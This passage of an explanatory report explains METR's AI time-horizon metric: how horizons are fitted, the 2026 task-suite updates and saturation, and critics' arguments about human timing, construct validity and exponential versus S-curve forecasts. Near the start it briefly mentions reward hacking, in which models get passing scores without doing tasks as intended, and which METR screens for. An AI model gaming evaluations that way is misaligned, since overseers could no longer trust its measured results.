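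METR ran each model about eight times on every task in the original study, and has since used six runs per task. The roughly one thousand runs per model could finish within a day, but the work usually takes one or two weeks because of breakdowns and checking. Much of the checking is for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and correct any wrong scores.

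Each run counts as either a success or a failure, even on tasks with graded scores. A model that gets most of the way to the human score on a RE-Bench problem receives no credit, so improvement on the hardest tasks can go unnoticed until a model passes the threshold. GPT-2 can take in too little text at once to use the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues entered a zero for it on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because the much more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them. They found that removing these zeros made a negligible difference to the results.

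METR's researchers also read failed runs to see what had changed between generations. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did this in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but the drop in repeated mistakes fits the idea that agents had become better at long sequences of steps.

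### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time t for each task and a record of whether the model succeeded. It fits a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of success and t is in minutes, the curve is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Since log₂(1) is zero, α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time task length doubles. The fitting program finds the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

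At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0, so solving for t gives a 50% horizon of 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

Take a model with α = 5 and β = 0.7. Its 50% horizon is 2^7.14, or about 141 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^5.16, or about 36 minutes. With this β, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds:

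| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours 21 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 43 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 9 hours 25 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In this example, the model completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon and 80% of tasks a quarter as long. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.386/β), so it depends only on β. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a larger ratio. In the March 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio close to the one in this example.

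Anyone who needs an AI to be reliable will want an even higher threshold. The model in the example has a 99% horizon of only a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few defective tasks could change the result. METR expects 99% horizons to show a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 and 213 days, respectively.

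The curve mainly describes what share of the tasks at each length a model can do, so an even chance of success at a given length doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. For GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, METR looked at results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

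The method borrows from item-response theory, a family of statistical methods used in educational testing, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can express ability in minutes and hours. This requires assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In the original study, the models' average success rate did closely track the logarithm of human time, with a correlation of 0.91. The statistician Fithian (2026) relaxed the assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that it fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

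### What the hours refer to

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human five hours, though many people think it means that an AI can work alone for that long. Agents usually need less time. METR explains that this is partly because they can often write a program in one go, where a person would try several versions, and because they have less to look up.

An agent can work for a long time without having a long time horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, it may run for days, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each have solved one. The long tasks METR has in mind cannot be split this way. In debugging a complex system, for example, each repair may reveal another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

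### Fitting the trend line

METR plots each model at the date its developer announced it. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the vertical axis is in doublings and the horizontal axis is in days, the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope.

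The March 2025 version of the study estimated the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. A later version, which included o3, lowered the estimate to 207 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with other tasks. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing the same family to come up more than once, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It recalculates the doubling time from this new sample and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval.

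The bootstrap shows how much the results depend on which tasks were in the suite, but it treats the human times as exact. An error that mainly affects the short tasks would change the slope of the line, and the study contains an example. As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real repairs to open-source software for which annotators estimated the human times. For models from 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days on this benchmark, against 104 days on METR's own tasks. METR then timed people on some of the easiest repairs and found that they took much longer than the annotators had estimated. Underestimating the times for easy tasks makes the horizons of the weaker, earlier models too short, which makes the line too steep.

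In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. A month is about 170 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that takes a little over four years and gives a date in the middle of 2029, inside their range. Even if every horizon in the paper were ten times too long, the date would be less than two years later. Kwa and colleagues also noted that the models of 2024 and early 2025 lay above the long-run line, though by too little to rule out noise.

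### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This brought the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

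METR tested 14 models again. These are some of the horizons in minutes, with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
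| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Nearly every new estimate fell within the old interval, but the estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up, so the trend became steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though no new model had come out. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so that the plot now measures a slightly different quantity.

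The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, because they were no longer available or would have needed a different scaffold. It reused their old horizons. Points at the far end of a line strongly influence its slope, so the unchanged doubling time is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

METR also switched to different software for running its evaluations, so it could see how much horizons changed when the tasks stayed the same. Most changed little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164 on the 170 original tasks. Random variation between runs may account for much of this increase, but the increase is as large as several of the differences in the table, so it matters when comparing two models a few weeks apart.

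### When the tasks run out

METR's task suite can become saturated like any other test, and this first appears on the plot as very wide confidence intervals. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few failures among the longest ones.

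Claude Opus 4.5 had this problem on the original suite. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours, so the top was more than 11 times the bottom. The interval extended much further above the estimate than below it because the tasks Opus 4.5 completed set a firm lower limit on its ability, while there was little evidence of how much more it could do. With the long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1, that ratio fell to 4.3, about the same as for GPT-5.

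The improvement lasted for one model. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the online magazine Aigazine reported METR's first estimate as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 hours to nearly 98. The interval was wide mostly because METR had so few long tasks, though the magazine took it as a sign of how variable long stretches of AI work can be.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there are few data. The penalty matters most for the strongest models. If it makes the curve too flat, for example, the curve for a model that completes most tasks falls to 50% at too long a task length, and the horizon comes out too high. Two days later, Cotra, who works at METR, gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This estimate is lower than the earlier one, probably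 because of the correction. If so, a technical setting in the fit moved the newest point on the plot by two and a half hours, more than the entire horizon of o3.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The top of the interval is over 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The plot could show that Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the models of early 2025, but could hardly show the size of its lead over Opus 4.5.

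Within weeks of the enlarged suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In April, the journalist Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A dot above 16 hours means that a model can do nearly everything in the suite, but the dot's height adds little information. A doubling time calculated from several such dots would depend largely on how the fitting program handles a few failures.

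The plot omits some of the best models. METR published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 that spring, and it attributes such gaps to its limited capacity. A stretch without new points is therefore not evidence that progress has paused.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Other new tasks were more open-ended, including some that test judgement, and the models did less well on these.

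The technology writer Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. These figures fit the earlier data reasonably well. Growing from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025 to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is ten and a half months, which leads to early October 2026.

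The doubling time on the original plot was seven months, not four as Faisal and Newsroom America both report. The four-month figure corresponds to the faster trend among models released since 2023, which was 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is only 16% shorter than that. In January, revising the tasks had by itself shortened the doubling time by a fifth, so a 16% drop after another revision doesn't clearly show that progress has sped up. The new figure does show that the fast pace continued through most of 2026, at time horizons well past the 16 hours beyond which the previous task suite no longer gave reliable measurements.

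Longer tasks also take more hours of human work to measure. Three attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, over a thousand more than people spent on the whole original study. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks in that study failed. METR can avoid this work by estimating the times, but then the top of the plot depends on the accuracy of the estimates. At the reported pace, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working month in a little over seven months, and a person would then need a month for each attempt at a task of that length.

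## Whether the vertical axis measures capability

METR calculates a model's time horizon by timing a small group of engineers on a set of tasks, recording which tasks the model completes, and fitting a curve to the results. Critics have objected to all three steps.

Some critics question the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. An error that changes all of these times by the same factor shifts the line, while an error only in the times for long tasks changes its slope, and so the doubling time. Other critics accept the line's height and slope but deny that it shows capability.

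### The human times

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR had recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the typical task had about three successful attempts. Witkin thinks three people from one social network cannot represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

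METR also paid these engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. The main incentive to work faster was a bonus for the fastest person on each task, equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. On a task that averages four hours, at $75 an hour, the bonus is $300. Finishing an hour sooner costs an engineer $75, so hurrying pays only if it raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. It may do so for a fast engineer, but a slow one has little reason to hurry.

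METR found further evidence of this when its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Outside contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers, which Witkin cites as a sign that the horizons exaggerate how much skilled labour a model can replace.

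These flaws mostly make the human times too long, which makes the horizons too long as well. METR largely agrees that the level of the horizons is uncertain. In a note for METR that month, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Using the ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would by itself raise the human times by about 25%, and top engineers would have been faster than the ones METR hired. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer because the models attempt the same tasks, but Kwa saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He did defend the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months.

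Witkin answers this defence by arguing that the errors vary with task length. A specialist can save little time on a task that takes a minute, but perhaps a great deal on one that takes a day. If so, correcting the times would shorten long tasks proportionally more than short ones and make the line shallower.

As a rough calculation, suppose specialists would need only a tenth of the measured time on tasks of about two hours, but would save no time on tasks of a few seconds. The horizon of o3 would fall from 110 minutes to 11, and the growth since GPT-2 would shrink from 11.7 doublings to 8.4. The doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to nine and a half, which is still fast exponential growth. The recent trend is more sensitive to this correction. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every five months. Dividing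 only the Opus 4.5 figure by ten would leave 3.2 doublings, or one every ten months.

Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that progress has sped up than against the six-year trend. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has a similar worry, that a systematic error in the estimated times of the longest tasks could cause METR to misjudge how much horizon growth accelerated in 2025.

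Other errors would tilt the line the opposite way, making growth look slower than it was. Time spent reading instructions adds proportionally far more to a ten-minute task than to a ten-hour one, so removing it would lower the horizons of models near the ten-minute level and make later growth look faster. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look too short, which also understates growth.

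Witkin also pointed out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and he predicted that realistic intervals for those times would be enormous. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesswork on tasks that nobody had completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error could still move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time hardly changed.

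The reanalysis answers the objection that three people per task are too few to establish a trend, but it doesn't show how long specialists would take, because it still relies on METR's engineers. ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that can't be detected in the public data: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The times for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

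Contamination occurs when a model has seen a task or its solution during training, and better timing would not fix it. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Newer models have probably had more chances to see this material than older ones, which would make the trend too steep, though nobody has measured by how much.

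METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives further support for the slope. It found broadly similar trends on other kinds of task, though the data were noisier. Witkin replied in a discussion at the online magazine Transformer that many of those benchmarks have the same flaws: annotators often guessed the human times, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these tests. He is right that the benchmarks are not independent checks. But training a model to program does make it better at programming, so this objection mainly limits the kinds of work to which the trend applies.

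Witkin makes a similar point about METR's tasks, which a program can score and in which a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, as rated by METR, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. One reader replied that the graph clearly contained some information, and that critics should write down exactly where they expected the trend to fail.

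### Comparing models with people who fail

METR might also be understating progress. It uses the same 50% success threshold at every task length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares each model with METR's engineers to find the task length up to which the model is more reliable than they are.

The answer is where two logistic curves cross, one fitted to the model's results and one to the engineers'. In terms of METR's α and its slope β, the crossing point h satisfies

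log₂(h) = (α_model − α_human) / (β_model − β_human)

In the data the post used, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and the engineers had one of 98 minutes. But the engineers' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they were still better than GPT-5 at tasks longer than about four and a half hours. That crossing point is GPT-5's human-relative horizon. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. Extending the human-relative trend gives a horizon of one month in December 2026, almost four years earlier than extending METR's trend does.

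The formula becomes unstable when the two slopes are nearly equal, because its denominator approaches zero. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a slope of 0.58, compared with the engineers' 0.38, and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this number seriously.

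It also depends heavily on how hard METR's engineers tried. Their fitted curve puts their chance of success on a 16-hour task at 22%. If better-motivated engineers would have succeeded 50% of the time, the horizon of Opus 4.5 drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes. A measure based on the engineers' failures partly reflects their patience. According to Kwa, they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which is why METR leaves failures out of its human times.

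The post replies that stronger engineers would not much delay the date when models overtake them. It forecasts that models will become more reliable than METR's engineers at every task length in September 2026, and more reliable than hypothetical engineers who succeed 80% of the time on 16-hour tasks in April 2027. The delay is short because the post fits a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity on a definite date. The post acknowledges that the statistical case for that curve depends on whether a few early models are included.

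The 1.9-month doubling time describes a different, far less stable quantity, so it is not evidence that METR has measured its own slope wrongly. But the post does show that a 50% horizon is a poor definition of human level. If the curve for METR's engineers continued to month-long tasks, the engineers would succeed at about 3% of them, so a model could outperform them on such tasks long before its 50% horizon reached a month.

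### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Even perfectly accurate human times would be useful only if they indicated how hard a task is for an AI. METR's curve assumes that they do, and that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming the relationship.

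The simpler model replaces METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve can flatten or steepen but never fall, so longer tasks cannot be easier on average in the model. All 26 systems share the same curve and differ only in ability.

The fuller model comes from item-response theory and estimates each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. The time a task takes humans sets its expected difficulty. The model then adjusts for the task's family and for the task itself, so one ten-minute task can be much harder than another. It also accounts for systems' tendency to get the same result when they repeat a task. A system gets the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, so six runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks.

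To test these models, Nguyen and Fithian hid about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted how the systems would do on them. They compared the predictions with those of a variant of METR's curve that already did better than the original on nearly every measure. Both new models beat this variant on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The new horizons for some of these systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

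This happens because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, but both increases are tenfold, so they look equally tall on a logarithmic scale.

Equal distances on the time-horizon plot therefore may not represent equal gains in ability. This is a problem when comparing doubling times from different parts of the line. Faster growth between 3 and 30 minutes, for example, could reflect the tasks in that range rather than faster progress in AI.

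Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the ability scores from their fuller model without converting them into time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, accounting for 99.6% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. They were visibly closer to METR's horizons than the fuller model's own time horizons were. METR's fit uses a system's results on every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on the estimate of overall ability but does affect the conversion of that ability into minutes.

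METR's plot seems to rank and space the systems well by general ability on these tasks, so it is useful for following progress. The times it assigns to them, such as "10 minutes", are less reliable, and Nguyen and Fithian think the quantity should not be called a time horizon if the true curve isn't straight.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's fitting procedure does not use systems' release dates, so the trend in horizons over time is an observation about the systems rather than a product of the procedure.

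The curve might have other flat or steep stretches beyond about 30 hours, where the current tasks end. Even if the pace of AI progress did not change, horizons would rise sharply on a flat stretch and stall on a steep one. Cotra gives a reason to expect something like a flat stretch. She suspects that most projects of many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A team can plan a month-long software project and work on the parts separately, whereas several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last.

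If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks it probably isn't, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that no list of tasks captures. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by how many days a large team would need. That would distinguish projects with many dependent steps from those with many independent ones, but METR would have to hire whole teams to measure it.

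For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may not predict its difficulty for AI at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. The price should roughly reflect the hours involved, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. A time horizon for such a benchmark would be meaningless. Kwa says he still doesn't know why there is no correlation.

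### Turning scores into hours

If the dots on METR's plot are really ability scores converted into hours, the exponential may come from the conversion. The pseudonymous shash42, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the plot's critics, made this argument in December 2025. Using only each model's overall success rate and the task lengths, and ignoring which tasks the model had solved, shash42 reproduced METR's straight line.

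A simplified example shows why this works. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 16 hours long, they cover almost 16 doublings, so about 6% of the tasks fall within each doubling.

| Share of tasks completed, shortest first | Longest task completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 75% | 1 hour |
| 87.5% | 4 hours |
| 100% | 16 hours |

Each additional 6% of the tasks that a model solves doubles its horizon, whatever its starting score. If scores rise by the same number of points each year, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. On METR's real suite, one doubling also corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

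A METR researcher replied that the logistic curve was not responsible, since other curves also produced exponential growth. He attributed the growth to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the spread of tasks, which means that each additional solved task multiplies the horizon by about the same amount. But the steady rise in scores is an empirical finding. If each additional 6% had taken the AI companies twice as long as the last, the trend line would have flattened.

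The conversion also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, which METR's plotting choices could not make true. Human time explains 83% of the variation in models' average success, but when a reader removed the very short tasks, that share fell to about 51%. Success still declined with length at almost the same rate, so the relationship is real but much looser in the range where current models differ.

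The part of shash42's objection that still holds is about the word "exponential". The same results could be plotted as a steady rise in test scores, and neither plot is more accurate. Hours have an advantage for forecasting, though, because they have no ceiling as long as METR can add longer tasks.

The original suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models' horizons moved through in 2025. METR had published descriptions of its task families, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. A company that trained its models on similar problems, for whatever reason, could considerably raise their measured time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose fitted horizon was 59 minutes, solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the few between two and four.

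With so few tasks, better results can lower the horizon that the fitted curve gives. If one edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Kwa cautions that better results on very hard tasks can also lower a model's 80% horizon, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too high by about a factor of ten. That is a large error in level, but it amounts to 3.3 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at four months per doubling.

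These choices matter more as models approach the top of the suite. According to METR (2026), correcting the mistake in its regularization lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. Such an error changes the trend's slope as well as its level, although 20% is about a third of a doubling.

### Capability without a unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. It combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, few of which have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

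score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests.

On a benchmark with a = 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 88% is two units above that level, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary. GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale.

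METR's curve has the same form. Its log-odds of success can be written as β(log₂ h − log₂ t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the human time of the task, so log₂ h takes the place of C and log₂ t takes the place of D. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the index rises linearly and the horizon, which is 2 raised to the power of that ability, grows exponentially. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, and METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about three and a half points on the index.

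Gregory Lewis, another of the critics cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argued in August 2026 that neither the straight line nor the exponential shows the true shape of progress, because capability has no natural unit as temperature does. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C. But someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, though not 50% better.

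Lewis thinks item-response theory doesn't solve this problem. On the index, the step from 27% to 50% is one unit and the step from 50% to 88% is two because Epoch AI chose the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Even a perfect scale would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that translates into general capability.

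Lewis thinks it is a mistake to treat hours as a unit of capability, even though they are a real unit. By his figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The confidence intervals for both models are wide, but any exponential eventually leads to the same odd conclusion.

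He attributes the exponential to the time people need to solve problems, which grows by multiples as the problems get harder for them. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a specialist solves in an hour, but few people would call the specialist hundreds of times as capable. Psychologists find a similar pattern among test-takers, with differences in ability multiplying the time taken. If difficulty works this way, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

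None of this changes METR's estimate of how fast the horizon doubles. Lewis's argument applies to the inference from "the horizon doubled" to "AI became twice as capable", which the data do not support. It also makes extrapolation less secure. A trend that looks straight on one scale will curve on another, and if no scale is the natural one, it is harder to explain why the trend should stay straight on METR's. The best reason to expect it to stay straight is that it has done so for several years.

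Many forecasts don't need a unit of capability. A forecaster who predicts when models will complete month-long software tasks only has to be right about those tasks. Lewis recommends arguing about concrete things such as cybersecurity incidents or unemployment. He considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress, because people already know why they care about them.

Lewis also disputes a piece of evidence that capability has grown faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that draws three continuations of METR's plot, checks the faster growth of horizons since 2024 against Epoch AI's index and finds that the index sped up at about the same time. Lewis thinks the same flaw could affect both measures. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning, just as companies released models trained to reason. By his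 estimate, these benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would make scores rise faster once models got past the short tasks.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, which fits his account. But the join in METR's suite cannot easily explain the whole change. The short tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and by 2023 the best models already had horizons of several minutes, yet METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since 2024 than for those released since 2023.

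## Exponential, faster than exponential, or S-curve

Even if the vertical axis of METR's plot measured capability perfectly, a forecaster would still have to choose a curve. Several curves fit the data on past models about equally well, but their predictions of when future models will reach a given level differ by years.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Let E be the value that an exponential has reached by some date, and K the ceiling of an S-curve that started out along the same exponential. The logistic formula can then be written as

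h = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is small compared with K, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. If the ceiling is 100 hours, then when the exponential reaches 5 hours, the S-curve is at 5/1.05, or 4.76 hours. Five hours is about the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the confidence interval for that estimate runs from under 3 hours to over 12, which is much wider than the 14-minute gap between the curves.

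| Exponential | Ceiling of 10 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 5 hours | 3.33 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| 20 hours | 6.67 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 80 hours | 8.89 | 44.4 | 74.1 |
| 320 hours | 9.70 | 76.2 | 242 |

Even a ceiling of 10 hours would have put Opus 4.5 at 200 minutes, which is inside its interval.

The slope doesn't help distinguish an exponential from an S-curve either. A logistic curve's growth rate is its original rate multiplied by (1 − h/K), where h is the current time horizon and K is the ceiling. At 4.76 hours, with a ceiling of 100 hours, the growth rate has fallen by only 5%. A doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to 138, which is within the 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days that METR (2026) gives for the doubling time since 2023.

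*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens with S-curves in general. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about what will eventually slow it. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. Three perfect measurements would determine a logistic curve, but a real process need not be logistic. Growth might stay exponential up to half the ceiling and only then slow, in which case even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early stretch would be compatible with any higher ceiling.

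Sandberg and colleagues also found that people who fit S-curves too early tend to wrongly place the inflection point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, the fitted inflection point moved forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point arrived. A likely reason is that an S-curve looks like an exponential when its inflection point is distant, so a small dip in the latest data is enough to pull the fitted inflection point towards the present.

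It is just as easy to mistake a logistic curve for an exponential. *Distinguishing logistic curves* illustrates this with a logistic curve whose initial growth rate is 1, which nearly matches an exponential with a growth rate of 0.69 up to the inflection point. Someone who fitted an exponential to the curve up to that point would get a good match and have no warning that growth was about to slow.

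### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress might already be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves. On a logarithmic scale, overestimating GPT-2's horizon by a factor of two is as large an error as overestimating GPT-5's by the same factor. In raw time, the first error is 2 seconds and the second is over two hours, and their method squares the errors, which makes the imbalance far greater. The models released before late 2024 therefore had almost no influence on the curve. The later models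 cover little more than a year of progress, which looks nearly straight on a linear axis, as does a logistic curve around its inflection point. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

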